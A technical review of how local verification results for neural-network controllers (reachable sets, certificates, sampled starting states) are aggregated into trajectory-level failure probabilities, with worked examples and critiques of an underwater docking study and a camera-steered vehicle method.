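# Quantitative reliability assessment of learned controllers: from local verification evidence to trajectory-level safety claims

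## From a local certificate to a claim about whole trajectories

A learned controller, or policy, is a function, usually a neural network, that maps a machine's observations or state to a control action. It is produced by training rather than derived from an engineer's equations. Quantitative reliability assessment tries to give a defensible estimate of how often the machine will end up somewhere dangerous, such as in a collision or off the edge of a runway. The main obstacle is that verification tools can prove statements about a network's behaviour in one small region of states or at one time step, but operators need the probability that an entire run stays safe.

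### The closed loop

A controller's action moves the machine, and the machine's new state becomes the controller's next input. A wrong action therefore changes later inputs, whereas an image classifier can mislabel one picture without changing the next. The controller and the system it steers together form the closed loop. A trajectory is the sequence of states in one run, and the horizon is the number of time steps a safety claim covers.

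Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe a typical case from a yearly friendly competition between verification tools, in which one car follows another. Every 0.1 seconds, a network with five layers of 20 neurons computes the following car's acceleration from the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car in front and the relative speed. The car in front suddenly slows down, and the tools must check whether the gap stays above a safe distance for the next 5 seconds. The network makes 50 control decisions in that time, and a weak response at the third changes the input to all the later ones.

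The formal version is short. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, let one step take the state x to

x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + w)·δ,

where F(x) is the system's own motion, u(x) the network's output, B a matrix that converts this output into motion, w a bounded disturbance and δ the length of the time step. Applying the step to a whole set of starting states X₀ gives a set X₁, then X₂, and so on up to the horizon. These are the reachable sets: X₇ contains every state the closed loop can be in at step 7 when it starts anywhere in X₀. The loop avoids danger if none of them overlaps the unsafe states.

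### Three forms of local certificate

A local certificate is a proof about the controller or the closed loop that covers only one region of states, one starting region or one time step. Local certificates vary considerably in what they prove.

One form of local certificate lists the actions the network can choose in a cell, which is one of the small regions into which the verifier divides the state space. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (Katz, Julian and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a slippery square world that has a pit in the middle and a goal in the upper right corner. The agent can move up, down, left or right. It moves in the intended direction with probability 0.7 and in each of the other directions with probability 0.1. In the bottom left cell, the network chooses "right" at some points and "up" at others. The verification tool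 therefore returns the set {right, up}, which proves that the network never chooses "left" or "down" in that cell. The set contains no information about where the agent lands afterwards.

Another form is a chain of reachable sets from one starting region. In the cruise-control case, the region is a box in which the leading car is between 90 and 110 metres along the road, the following car is between 10 and 11 metres along it, and each speed lies within a range of 0.2 metres per second. The tool repeatedly propagates the whole box through the network and the equations of motion to obtain a range of possible distances between the cars at each moment. If this range stays above the range of required distances (10 metres plus 1.4 seconds of travel, so about 52 metres at the start), every trajectory from the box is safe for 5 seconds. Three of the competing tools proved this in 0.5 to 3.2 seconds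 of computing. The proof covers the full 5 seconds, but only for runs that start in the box.

The remaining form is an inequality that compares a function of the current state with its expected value one step later. Suppose a vehicle is on a line of positions from 0, a dock where it stops for good, to 10, a cliff. At each step it moves one position up or down with equal probability. Let V(x) = x/10. This function is never negative, it equals 1 at the cliff, and its expected next value never exceeds its present value, which makes it a supermartingale along the run. A standard theorem then bounds the probability of ever reaching the cliff by the value of V at the start, so from position 1 the probability is at most 0.1. Calculating this bound doesn't require following any trajectory. For realistic systems no one can guess V, so *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic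 Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) trains a second neural network to serve as V and then proves that it meets a stricter condition of this type, one that also covers reaching a goal.

### Robust at every step, unsafe over the run

Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, classify verification methods by temporal scope, by whether they are formal or probabilistic, and by the strength of their guarantees. Step-wise methods analyse a single evaluation of the policy under bounded inputs, while multi-step methods analyse the policy and its environment running together. In their step-wise example, a robot with a lidar sensor faces an obstacle straight ahead, and the verifier has to show that no sensor noise up to a given size makes the network choose "forward". General-purpose network verifiers can do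 this without a model of the environment, which helps explain why step-wise tools are the most mature. Without such a model, however, they cannot establish whether a whole run is safe. Marzari et al. warn that a policy that is robust at every step may still violate safety because errors compound over a long horizon.

Ordinary error growth can take a vehicle outside the region its local certificates cover. Suppose the certificates cover all states within 10 centimetres of a planned path, and the vehicle starts 2 centimetres off the path. If the closed loop increases the deviation by 2 percent per step, the vehicle leaves the certified region at step 82. The certificates are still true, but they no longer apply to the vehicle's state.

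Multi-step methods address this directly, but there are fewer of them (three entries in the survey's comparison table). Marzari and colleagues find that they lack standard benchmarks, which they attribute to the difficulty of modelling dynamics, uncertainty and requirements over time. The competition, now in its eighth edition, partly qualifies this finding, since in 2026 four tools worked on 12 shared closed-loop problems on the same hardware. However, Sasaki and colleagues report that the competition keeps its specifications in a plain text file because there is no standard format, and that the networks have at most a thousand neurons. The tools also only have to give a verdict on each problem, not a failure probability. Probabilistic results therefore come mostly from systems that each research group chose for itself, which makes them hard to compare across groups.

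### "Not verified" and "unsafe"

Exact reachable sets usually cannot be computed, so tools compute an over-approximation, which is a larger set that certainly contains the true one. If the larger set does not overlap the danger zone, neither does the true set, and safety is proved. If it does overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may consist entirely of states that no trajectory visits. The competition therefore has three verdicts. "Verified" means a proof of safety, "falsified" means a concrete run that breaks the specification, and "unknown" means neither.

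Verification results can depend heavily on the tool. For one controller in a two-link inverted pendulum benchmark, CORA returned "unknown" after 5.6 seconds. CROWN-Reach verified the same controller after splitting the starting region into 225 pieces, and JuliaReach verified it with 72 pieces and 14 minutes of computing. A spacecraft-docking benchmark remains open. Simulated runs look stable, but according to the report, CORA's computed set "explodes" within the 40-second horizon. JuliaReach could prove safety only after halving the range of starting velocities.

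This growth occurs because each step starts from the enlarged set produced by the previous one, so the slack compounds just as physical errors do. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a certified drug-delivery system, gives this as the reason why closed-loop tools of this kind are limited to finite horizons. Splitting the starting region tightens the sets again, but the computation required rises steeply with the number of state variables, and Akinwande and colleagues still call scalability the central obstacle.

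Katz and colleagues point out that reachability analysis flags a state as reachable without indicating how likely the system is to reach it. When the system's motion is random, an unsafe state that it reaches once in a billion runs makes the whole system "unsafe", which is correct but almost useless to anyone who wants a probability.

### Failure probability, operational profile, confidence

The measure operators can use is the failure probability per trajectory, the chance that a randomly chosen run enters an unsafe state before the horizon. In *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2022) derive it from the older practice of rating conventional safety-critical software by its probability of failure per random demand, and image classifiers by their probability of misclassification per random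 image. For a learned controller, the equivalent is the probability of a crash per random initial state. Dong and colleagues call this probability "reliability", so a lower reliability number is better in their usage.

The operational profile defines what "random" means here. It is the probability distribution of the conditions, often the starting states, that the system meets in use, and the idea comes from software reliability engineering. For example, a vehicle's starting states might fall into an easy, a moderate and a hard region, with failure probabilities of 0, 0.01 and 0.2. If 90 percent of missions start in the easy region, 9 percent in the moderate and 1 percent in the hard one, the overall failure probability is 0.0029. If the shares change to 50, 30 and 20 percent, it rises to 0.043, about fifteen times as high, even though the network's weights are the same. A reliability figure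 is therefore incomplete without the profile used to calculate it.

When a bound on failure probability is estimated from samples, it comes with a separate quantity, the confidence level. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) states its results this way, as upper bounds on a failure probability "with confidence levels". A 95 percent confidence level means that the statistical procedure, repeated on fresh samples, would yield a true bound at least 95 percent of the time. It is not the probability that the next run is safe. After 3,000 independent runs without a failure, an assessor can claim a failure probability below 0.0010 with 95 percent confidence, or below 0.0015 with 99 percent confidence. The same data support both claims, but the bound is weaker at the higher confidence level.

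### Why steps do not simply add up

Suppose the failure probability is 0.001 at each step and a run lasts 200 steps. Two common formulas for the probability of at least one failure during the run give different answers because they rest on different assumptions.

The union bound, also known as Boole's inequality, holds that the probability of at least one of several events never exceeds the sum of their probabilities. Here it gives a bound of 200 × 0.001 = 0.2, and it does not require the steps to be independent. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, write each term of the sum as the probability that the state at step k is unsafe, given the starting state and the policy. The 0.001 must thus hold for the states that the controller actually visits at step k. An average over the whole state space,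 or over a test set collected under another controller, is not enough, because a policy might fail in only a thousandth of all states but steer the system into them.

The product formula gives 1 − (1 − 0.001)²⁰⁰ = 0.181 for the probability of failure within 200 steps. It comes from multiplying the chances of surviving each step given survival so far, and it is a valid upper bound if the failure probability of the next step is at most 0.001 after every safe history. The steps need not be independent, although textbooks often assume they are. The risk may depend on the past in any way, as long as it never exceeds 0.001. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, a study of AI agents that overlook earlier safety instructions, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a corresponding lower bound. If the risk is at least ε after every safe history, the chance of a violation within n opportunities is at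 least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. They note that this bound also holds without independence.

Two artificial systems show how much these conditions matter. In the first, a hidden fault causes a failure at a step drawn uniformly from 1 to 1,000. Each step has a failure probability of 0.001, and a run of 200 steps fails with probability exactly 0.2. The product formula understates this probability because the risk at the next step rises as the run continues without failure, reaching 1 in 801 after 199 safe steps. In the second, one sensor in a thousand is defective from the outset and puts the vehicle in an unsafe state at every step. The failure probability is again 0.001 per step, but it is also 0.001 for the whole run, so the union bound overstates it by a factor of 200. A per-step failure probability of 0.001 is compatible with any failure probability from 0.001 to 0.2 for a 200-step run.

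Wang and Gros trace the pessimism of the union bound to this neglect of correlation over time. They also invert the formula to find how safe each step must be. For a 200-step mission to succeed with probability 0.99 under the bound, each step must be safe with probability 0.99995, and this requirement soon approaches certainty as missions lengthen. With a failure risk of 0.001 per step, the union bound reaches 1 after 1,000 steps and becomes uninformative, while the product formula gives 0.632. For very small risks, the two nearly agree. At 0.00001 per step, both give about 0.002 over 200 steps, and the source of the per-step figure matters far more than the choice of formula.

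One way to lose less is to bound risk over several steps at a time. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this and applies the union bound to the resulting blocks. Total risk still grows with time, but at most linearly. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) likewise points out that small risks accumulate even when a controller keeps the system inside its safe set with high probability at each moment. It concludes that long-term safety needs a condition on the long-term probability itself.

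### Two directions of aggregation

Local evidence thus has to be combined over starting conditions, over time, or both. Aggregation over starting conditions weights the failure probability of each starting region, or a bound on it, by the operational profile. If the regions do not overlap and together cover everything that can occur, the weighted sum is exact, and the uncertainty lies in the profile and the regional figures. A chain of reachable sets already spans the horizon, so it needs only this kind of aggregation. Aggregation over time extends single-step evidence to the horizon through a sum, a product, a model of how one cell leads to another, or an inequality that holds at every state. Lists of possible actions and one-step inequalities need aggregation over time, and the result depends on which states the closed loop visits and how the risk at one step relates to what happened before.

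## An underwater docking vehicle certified region by region

A BlueROV2 is a small underwater vehicle with a front camera and eight thrusters. Dong and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and reward, to train a controller that steers one into a docking cage. In *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* (2024), they estimated how often this controller would crash. They used a reachability tool to check the docking run from one small region of starting states at a time, then combined the verdicts in a sum weighted by the operational profile, so the assessment aggregates only over starting conditions.

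### From images to starting regions

The weighted sum comes from the group's earlier work on image classifiers, which aimed to estimate the probability that a network mislabels the next random image. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* introduced the sum, and Dong, Huang and colleagues extended it to larger problems in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021). They argue that almost no network withstands every possible disturbance and that every practical application accepts some risk. The proportion of bad inputs therefore matters more than whether any exist.

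The model divides the space of inputs into m cells. Let Opᵢ be the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ the probability that the network mislabels it if it does. The overall probability of misclassification is then

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ.

The hard part is estimating the two sets of numbers.

To estimate λᵢ, an assessor has to know the correct label for the whole cell. The group relies on the observation that pictures of different classes in real image datasets lie at least some distance 2r apart, so a cell smaller than r should contain only one class. Typically, r is three to seven times the size of the disturbances in robustness studies. Their running example is a set of coloured points in a unit square. They estimated r at 0.004013 from the data and cut the square into 250 × 250 cells with sides of 0.004. A cell that contains labelled data takes its label from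 them. An empty cell takes the label that the network predicts most often at random points inside it, which only works if the network is mostly right there. If a cell contains conflicting labels, λᵢ is set to 1. In all other cells, random sampling gives the error rate.

The weights come from kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on every recorded input and averages the bumps. The height of the resulting surface at a cell's centre, multiplied by the cell's area of 0.000016, approximates Opᵢ. Compared with equal weights, these weights raised the estimated misclassification probability from 0.0030 to 0.0049, because the network's errors clustered in the middle of the square, where inputs were most common. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, they lowered the estimate from 0.107 to 0.037.

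The confidence bound in the unit-square example is less trustworthy than the estimate. The reported mean is 0.004891, the variance is 0.000004, and the 97.5 percent upper bound is 0.004899. The formula for the bound adds 1.96 times the square root of the variance to the mean, which would give 0.0088. The reported bound matches the formula only if the reported "variance" is a standard deviation.

The calculation also treats the errors in all cells as independent, an assumption that the group concedes is hard to justify. The bumps have a width parameter of 0.2, fifty times the side of a cell, so an error in the estimated profile raises or lowers the values of many neighbouring cells together. If 62,500 equally important cells each had an independent error of 10 percent, their sum would typically be off by only 0.04 percent, but if they all shared the same 10 percent error, the sum would be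 off by 10 percent.

Dong, Huang and colleagues had already applied the reliability model for classifiers to a simulated BlueROV2, in which a network recognised pipes, barrels and the docking cage while separate software did the steering. A wrong label was one of many possible causes of a collision. The 2024 docking controller turns observations directly into actions, so the reliability model needed a unit of failure other than the wrong label.

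| | Image classifier | Docking controller |
|---|---|---|
| Random event | One image | One starting state |
| Region | Small ball of similar images | Small ball of starting states |
| Size of the region | Distance between classes | Bound on the observation error |
| Local evidence | Share of mislabelled images | Reachable sets along the run |
| Failure | Wrong label | Overlap with an unsafe area |

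The classifier model assumes that successive inputs are independent, but successive observations in one docking run are not. Counting the whole run as a single trial removes this problem, because only the starting states of different runs then have to be independent.

The translation also loses some detail, because a classifier cell can be partly verified. If a proof covers 80 percent of a cell and inputs are spread evenly within it, the cell's failure rate is at most 0.2. A starting region of the docking vehicle is either verified, with a failure rate of 0, or unverified, with a failure rate counted as 1 in the sum.

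### Following a region through the network

The vehicle's sensors are inaccurate, so its true path may hit the cage even when the observed path passes it safely. Dong and colleagues therefore start the local check from a box around the observed starting state, large enough to contain the true one, and propagate the whole box.

The simplest way to propagate a box is interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest value of each quantity but not how quantities depend on each other. If x lies between 1 and 2, then x − x is zero, but interval arithmetic returns the range from −1 to 1. In a closed loop, the vehicle's position enters both the network and the equations of motion, so interval arithmetic loses this dependence at every step.

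A Taylor model keeps some of the dependence. It consists of a polynomial p and an error interval I, and the true value lies in p(x) + I for every x in the domain. Dong and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic with two models for x between −1 and 1:

- 1 − 0.5x², with error interval [−0.1, 0.1]
- x + 0.1x⁴, with error interval [−0.2, 0.2]

Adding the two models means adding their polynomials and their error intervals separately. The sum is 1 + x − 0.5x² + 0.1x⁴, with error interval [−0.3, 0.3], and its values lie between −0.7 and 1.9. As plain intervals, the two models are [0.4, 1.1] and [−1.2, 1.3], which add up to [−0.8, 2.4]. The Taylor model gives a tighter range because 1 − 0.5x² is largest at x = 0 and x + 0.1x⁴ is largest at x = 1, so they cannot both reach their maximum at the same x. Multiplication is similar, except that terms above a chosen order move into the error interval.

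Each layer of a neural network first forms weighted sums of its inputs, which Taylor models handle easily. It then applies an activation function to each sum. The most common one, ReLU, returns positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. It has a kink at zero, so it has no Taylor expansion there. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *POLAR*, the tool on which the docking study builds, get around this with Bernstein polynomials. These approximate any continuous function σ on an interval [a, b] from its values at k + 1 equally spaced points:

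p(y) = Σ σ(a + i(b − a)/k) · C(k, i) · (y − a)ⁱ(b − y)ᵏ⁻ⁱ / (b − a)ᵏ, summed over i = 0, …, k,

where C(k, i) is the binomial coefficient. For ReLU on the interval from −1 to 1 with k = 2, the three values are 0, 0 and 1, and the formula reduces to p(y) = (y + 1)²/4. This curve never falls below ReLU, and the gap is widest at y = 0, where it is 0.25. Lowering the curve by 0.125 and attaching the error interval [−0.125, 0.125] therefore gives a valid Taylor model of ReLU.

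Dong and colleagues noticed that most neurons do not need this approximation. If a neuron's input lies in the range [a, b], three cases are possible:

- If b ≤ 0, the output is exactly 0.
- If a ≥ 0, the output equals the input, and the Taylor model passes through unchanged.
- If the range contains zero on its inside, the Bernstein approximation applies.

In the experiments, most neurons had entirely negative ranges. Skipping the approximation for these neurons saves time and adds no error. Mean computing time fell from 128.5 seconds with the original POLAR method to 6.7 seconds. If these times are for one starting region, 500 regions would take about 56 minutes instead of 18 hours.

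The 19-fold speed-up made it practical to analyse 500 regions, but it is weak evidence about which tool is fastest. Dong and colleagues ran both methods in Python, whereas POLAR is a C++ program that verified six small ReLU benchmarks in 1 to 19 seconds each. Their baseline also spent much of its time sampling each activation function to estimate the approximation error, while Huang and colleagues describe a shortcut for ReLU that evaluates the error at zero, as in the example above. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a successor from POLAR's developers, added another faster treatment of ReLU and parallel computing. The docking study does not include a comparison with that version.

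The size of the starting box matters at least as much as the treatment of ReLU. Huang and colleagues tested POLAR on a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables over 50 control steps. Making the starting box eight times as wide increased computing time from 270 to 1,271 seconds and enlarged the error interval for one variable about 600-fold. With lower-order polynomials, POLAR could not complete the computation for the wider box.

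It is unclear how much of a Taylor model's advantage survives in the docking study. In POLAR, the polynomial is a function of the starting state, so the tool can trace each later state back to its starting state. Dong and colleagues describe their polynomial as the centre of the box and the error interval as its radius. Taken literally, this puts all the uncertainty into the error interval and makes the method behave much like interval arithmetic. But their equations allow the polynomial to vary with the state, so the description may just be imprecise.

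### The weighted sum and the experiments

At the global level, Dong and colleagues divide the starting states into regions Cᵢ and compute

failure probability = Σ G(Cᵢ) · (1 − Pr(Cᵢ)),

where G(Cᵢ) is the weight of region i in the operational profile and Pr(Cᵢ) is the probability that a run from the region is safe. The reachability tool gives a yes or a no, so Pr(Cᵢ) is 1 for a verified region and 0 for any other. The sum is then simply the total weight of the regions that the tool could not verify.

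Suppose missions start in four regions, A to D, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and the tool verifies only A and B. The bound on the failure probability is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20. If 10 percent of runs from C and 60 percent of runs from D crash, the true failure probability is 0.15 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.045. The bound holds but is more than four times the true value. An assessor can lower it without changing the controller by splitting C into two equally likely halves. If the tool verifies one of them, the bound falls to 0.125.

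Dong and colleagues collected data from a water tank and tested 500 starting states. They compared their region-based estimate with a Monte Carlo estimate, which is made by simulating runs from individual starting points and counting the crashes. The region-based estimate was more pessimistic, as it should be, and it stabilized as the number of starting states grew. With the original POLAR method, almost every region came out as unsafe, and they left that result out of the comparison.

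The study found the controller unreliable, meaning that it failed often, and attributed this to training that rewarded fast, efficient docking and ignored safety. This is plausible for the crashes that occur in simulation. It does not explain the extra failures that the region-based method counts, which come from over-approximation or from rare crashes that the simulated runs missed. The study did not test the explanation directly by retraining a controller with safety in its reward.

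Dong and colleagues estimated the operational profile by placing the vehicle at random starting points. To check that they had enough of these, they compared successive estimates, 50 samples apart, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For two profiles p and q, this is the sum of pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) over all regions, and it is zero only if the profiles are identical. For example, the divergence between (0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05) and (0.52, 0.28, 0.15, 0.05) is about 0.001. The divergences in the study approached zero.

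This shows that more samples from the same source would hardly change the profile, but not that the source resembles real missions. Placing a vehicle at random in a laboratory tank will produce a stable profile of that tank, even if vehicles at sea mostly approach the cage from one side in a current. The classifier articles suggest building the profile from records of similar systems, simulation and expert judgement, and updating it during use. This is feasible because a profile needs only unlabelled data.

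Finally, Dong and colleagues ran the real vehicle in the tank, but only from starting states they had already verified as safe, because deliberate crashes would have been dangerous. In the docking run they present, the computed region stayed clear of the cage throughout. Such runs could have revealed an incorrect proof, but they can't be used to measure how pessimistic the bound is, because they don't show how many of the unverified regions are actually dangerous.

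The computed region in that display shows where the vehicle could be after its next move. To support a claim about every run from the starting box, the regions must form an unbroken chain from that box. If the calculation restarts from the vehicle's measured position at each step, it monitors one run and proves nothing about the others. Dong and colleagues mention updating the input interval at each step, but they do not make clear which of the two they did. They also show a run in which the region expanded until it touched the cage, although the vehicle was not near the region's edge. They count that starting region as unsafe.

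### Problems with the formula

The formula is sound if its terms mean the right things, and in several places the published description is too loose to guarantee this.

Dong and colleagues define the weight G(Cᵢ) as a probability density. A density is probability per unit of volume and can be far greater than 1, so it must be multiplied by the region's volume to serve as a weight. In the unit-square example, leaving out the cell area would turn the result of 0.0049 into about 306. The error may be only in the wording, since they refer to the classifier articles for how to estimate G, and those articles do multiply by the area.

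The safety term raises a similar question, because the formula evaluates it at the central point of a region and uses that point to represent all the others. This is valid if the verified box around the point fills the whole region. But the size of the box depends on the observation error, not on how the starting space is divided. If each box spans 5 percent of the range in each of three coordinates, 500 boxes cover at most 6.25 percent of the starting space. Nothing is proved about the rest, so the 500 verdicts are only a sample from the starting space.

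How to treat a sample depends on how the regions were chosen. The formula sums over m sampled regions out of d in total. If m is smaller than d, the plain sum leaves out the weight of every region nobody checked, and the result can fall below the true failure probability. There are three ways to correct this:

- If the starting states follow the operational profile, the assessor should take the plain average of the verdicts, without weights.
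- If every region had the same chance of selection, the assessor should divide the weighted sum by the total weight of the sampled regions. Dong, Huang and colleagues use this estimator for image datasets with too many cells to check.
- If the assessor wants a bound that does not depend on sampling, every unchecked region has to count as a failure. The first classifier article proposes this as an option, after checking the most heavily weighted cells until they make up, say, 99 percent of the profile. The rest then adds at most 0.01.

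Combining the first two corrections gives wrong answers. Suppose 80 percent of missions start in a region where they never fail and 20 percent start in one where they fail half the time, so the true failure probability is 0.1. If an assessor draws starting states from this profile and then weights them by the same profile, the estimate is about 0.03. The docking study may have this error, because its profile was generated by placing the vehicle at random, and its 500 starting states may have been generated the same way.

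Dong and colleagues also report no confidence interval. A curve that flattens as samples accumulate indicates that the estimate is stable, but not how far it could be from the truth. Even if all 500 starting regions had passed, 500 independent draws from the profile would show only that the failure probability is below about 0.006 at 95 percent confidence. Methods for camera-steered vehicles can derive such a bound from sampled starting states, whatever the distribution of those states.

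All the local verdicts also depend on a complete model of the vehicle and its surroundings, which Dong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. The reachability tool needs this model even though reinforcement learning can train a controller without one. If the model omits a current or the drag of a cable, the proof for every region may be correct for the model but not apply to the real vehicle. The weights and confidence levels in the formula do not account for this modelling error.

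The other limitation they name is scale. A grid with 250 divisions per coordinate has 62,500 cells in two dimensions and about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ in six.

### Splitting only where it helps

Two methods from 2026 for choosing regions together provide much of what the docking study lacks. *Sample-Free Safety Assessment of Neural Network Controllers via Taylor Methods* (Evans and Armellin, 2026) starts with one large region and uses an algorithm to divide it. The method expresses the outcome of a spacecraft's flight as a polynomial function of its starting state. When the polynomial's estimated error exceeds a tolerance, the algorithm halves the region along the coordinate that contributes most to the error. For a polynomial of order 4, halving the region reduces the worst-case error 32-fold.

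The first test used a controller that steers a spacecraft to a meeting point from a starting region of 110 by 300 metres. An outcome was acceptable if, at the closest approach, a combined measure of remaining distance and speed, scaled to 5 metres and 0.01 metres per second, was below a threshold. The algorithm divided the starting region into 35 subregions. Thirty of them passed, covering 92.2 percent of the region, and the other five were small and lay at one edge. No sampling correction is necessary because the subregions cover the whole region without overlap.

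The assessment of a second controller, for a flight from Earth to Mars, needed 478 subregions. In some directions, even the smallest deviation from the planned start fell in a subregion where the arrival speed could exceed the limit. Evans and Armellin acknowledge that this controller could be considered inadequate and recommend retraining and reassessing such a controller until it is acceptable. A map of failing subregions is more useful for that purpose than a single failure probability.

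The 92.2 percent falls short of a proved probability of success for two reasons. First, it is a share of area, so it equals a probability only if all starting states are equally likely. If most missions start near the centre, the chance of an acceptable outcome is higher. Weighting each subregion's verdict by the operational profile would fix this. Second, the error intervals are estimates, which is harder to fix. Evans and Armellin fit a curve to the size of the polynomial's coefficients and extrapolate to the first order they left out. This is reasonable, but it lacks the proof that comes with POLAR's error intervals.

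Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, weight regions by probability from the outset and compute lower and upper bounds on the probability of safe behaviour. They assume that the network's input follows a Gaussian distribution and divide the input space into boxes, which they call probabilistic hulls. A verification tool sorts the boxes into safe, unsafe and undecided. The lower bound is the total probability of the safe boxes, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of the unsafe boxes. The algorithm repeatedly splits the undecided box with the highest probability, using sampled points to place the cuts close to the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs.

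In the four-region example, a two-sided method would show how much of the 0.20 comes from actual failures. If the tool could prove that every run from one half of region D crashes, and that half has a probability of 0.025, the failure probability would lie between 0.025 and 0.20. An operator would then know that the controller fails in part of D, and that better verification alone could not bring the upper bound below 0.025.

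On nine networks from an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, Li and colleagues' bounds differed by 0.015 to 0.076. For one network, they showed in 47 seconds that the probability of a safe output was at least 0.985. The bounds were looser for a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, where 8 to 65 percent of the probability remained undecided, depending on the network and the property. Li and colleagues note that the number of boxes can still grow very quickly with the number of inputs.

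Their results also apply only to single decisions of the network, not to a whole run. To apply the method to the docking vehicle, an assessor would have to replace each check of one network output with a reachability calculation over the whole docking manoeuvre. At 6.7 seconds per region, 10,000 regions would take about 19 hours on one processor core.

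## Camera-steered vehicles verified from sampled starting states

A reachability tool's model must also describe the vehicle's sensors. Cameras are difficult to model because an image depends on lighting, road texture and weather as well as on the vehicle's position. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the camera with a neural network that generates images, and tests the method on a one-tenth-scale car and in simulations of aircraft taxiing, lane following and a drone.

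### Sampled starts and worst-case images

Ma and colleagues model a vehicle that receives the image h(s, ω) when it is in state s under visual conditions ω. The controller π turns the image into an action, and known equations of motion f give the next state. The camera function h and the distribution of starting states are both unknown. An assessor can collect starting states, for instance by annotating driving recordings, and a random sample of them supports a statistical bound without a known profile for weighting regions. Visual conditions are much harder to sample representatively, so the guarantee has to hold for all of them. They call this combination semi-probabilistic verification.

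A generator g(s, z) stands in for the camera. It takes the state s and a list z of ten numbers between −1 and 1, called latent variables, and returns a greyscale image. The latent variables account for differences between images taken from the same state. The generator is one half of a generative adversarial network (GAN). The other half learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic output.

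The proof assumes that for every state and every visual condition, some choice of z gives an image within a distance ε of the real one:

sup over s, ω of inf over z of ‖h(s, ω) − g(s, z)‖ ≤ ε.

The calculation begins with a set Ŝ₀ that contains only the sampled starting state. Each later set is

Ŝₜ₊₁ = { f(s, π(o)) : s is in Ŝₜ and o is within ε of g(s, z) for some z }.

By induction, Ŝₜ contains every state the real vehicle can reach at step t. This is true at step 0. Suppose it is true at step t, and the vehicle is in state s and receives the image o. Then s is in Ŝₜ, and by the assumption o lies within ε of an image the generator can produce for s. The calculation of Ŝₜ₊₁ therefore included o, so Ŝₜ₊₁ contains the vehicle's next state. If none of the sets up to step K contains an unsafe state, the vehicle is safe for K steps in all visual conditions.

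The argument needs no sum over time steps, because the assumption holds at every step with the same ε. The drawback is that z can take any value at each step, so the sets include runs in which bright sun and deep shade alternate from frame to frame. This makes the sets larger than necessary for conditions that persist.

### How close the generator comes to the camera

Ma and colleagues checked the assumption on separate test images. For each image, they ran a gradient-based search for the z with the smallest mean squared error, repeating this for generators with 2 to 64 latent variables. In all four settings, the average error fell quickly as the number of latent variables grew. They describe the check as pessimistic because the search can miss the best z.

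In another respect, the check is too optimistic, because it measures an average error, while the assumption limits the worst error over all states and conditions. An average error of 0.001 over 1,000 images could come from 999 perfect matches and one image with an error of 1. Even within one image of 8 by 16 pixels, a mean squared error of 0.001 allows one pixel to be off by 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. The results suggest that the generator is usually close, but they do not establish a value for ε, and the description of the verification runs doesn't mention one. If the tool used ε = 0, its proofs apply only to images that the generator can reproduce exactly.

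The generator's training images also don't cover the whole safe region. For simulated lane following, they cover offsets of up to 0.8 metres from the lane centre, but a run counts as safe up to 1 metre. For the aircraft, the figures are 10 and 12.5 metres. A run can therefore be verified even if it passes through the outer band, where the generator has no training images.

If the assumption fails at one step, the induction proves nothing about the rest of the run. Suppose that at each step of a 50-step run, the image has a 1 in 1,000 chance of lying further than ε from anything the generator can produce. By the union bound, up to 5 percent of runs contain such an image, so the bound on the probability of safety has to fall by 0.05, which is more than the study's entire 0.03 allowance for sampling error.

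### From a verified fraction to a probability

The allowance for sampling error comes from Hoeffding's inequality. Let α be the true probability that the tool can verify a random starting state, and α̂ the fraction it verified among N independent samples. Each sample counts as 1 or 0, and for such averages

Pr(|α̂ − α| ≥ t) ≤ 2·exp(−2Nt²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives, with confidence of at least 1 − δ,

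α ≥ α̂ − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N)).

If the image assumption holds, every verified start is safe, so the probability of a safe start is at least α. Ma and colleagues used 2,000 starts and δ = 0.05, which gives a deduction of 0.030. Even if all 2,000 starts are verified, the lower bound on the safety probability is 0.970. At δ = 0.01, the deduction is 0.036 and the highest possible bound falls to 0.964.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the same deduction whether half the starts pass or all of them, because it allows for the largest possible variance, which occurs when half pass. The exact binomial bound gives a smaller deduction near a perfect score, where the variance is smaller. If the tool cannot verify a fraction q of all starts, N random starts all pass with probability (1 − q)ᴺ. Setting this equal to δ gives q = 1 − δ^(1/N), which for 2,000 starts is about twenty times smaller than the Hoeffding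 deduction.

| | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Failure bound after 2,000 passes, Hoeffding | 0.030 | 0.036 |
| Failure bound after 2,000 passes, exact binomial | 0.0015 | 0.0023 |
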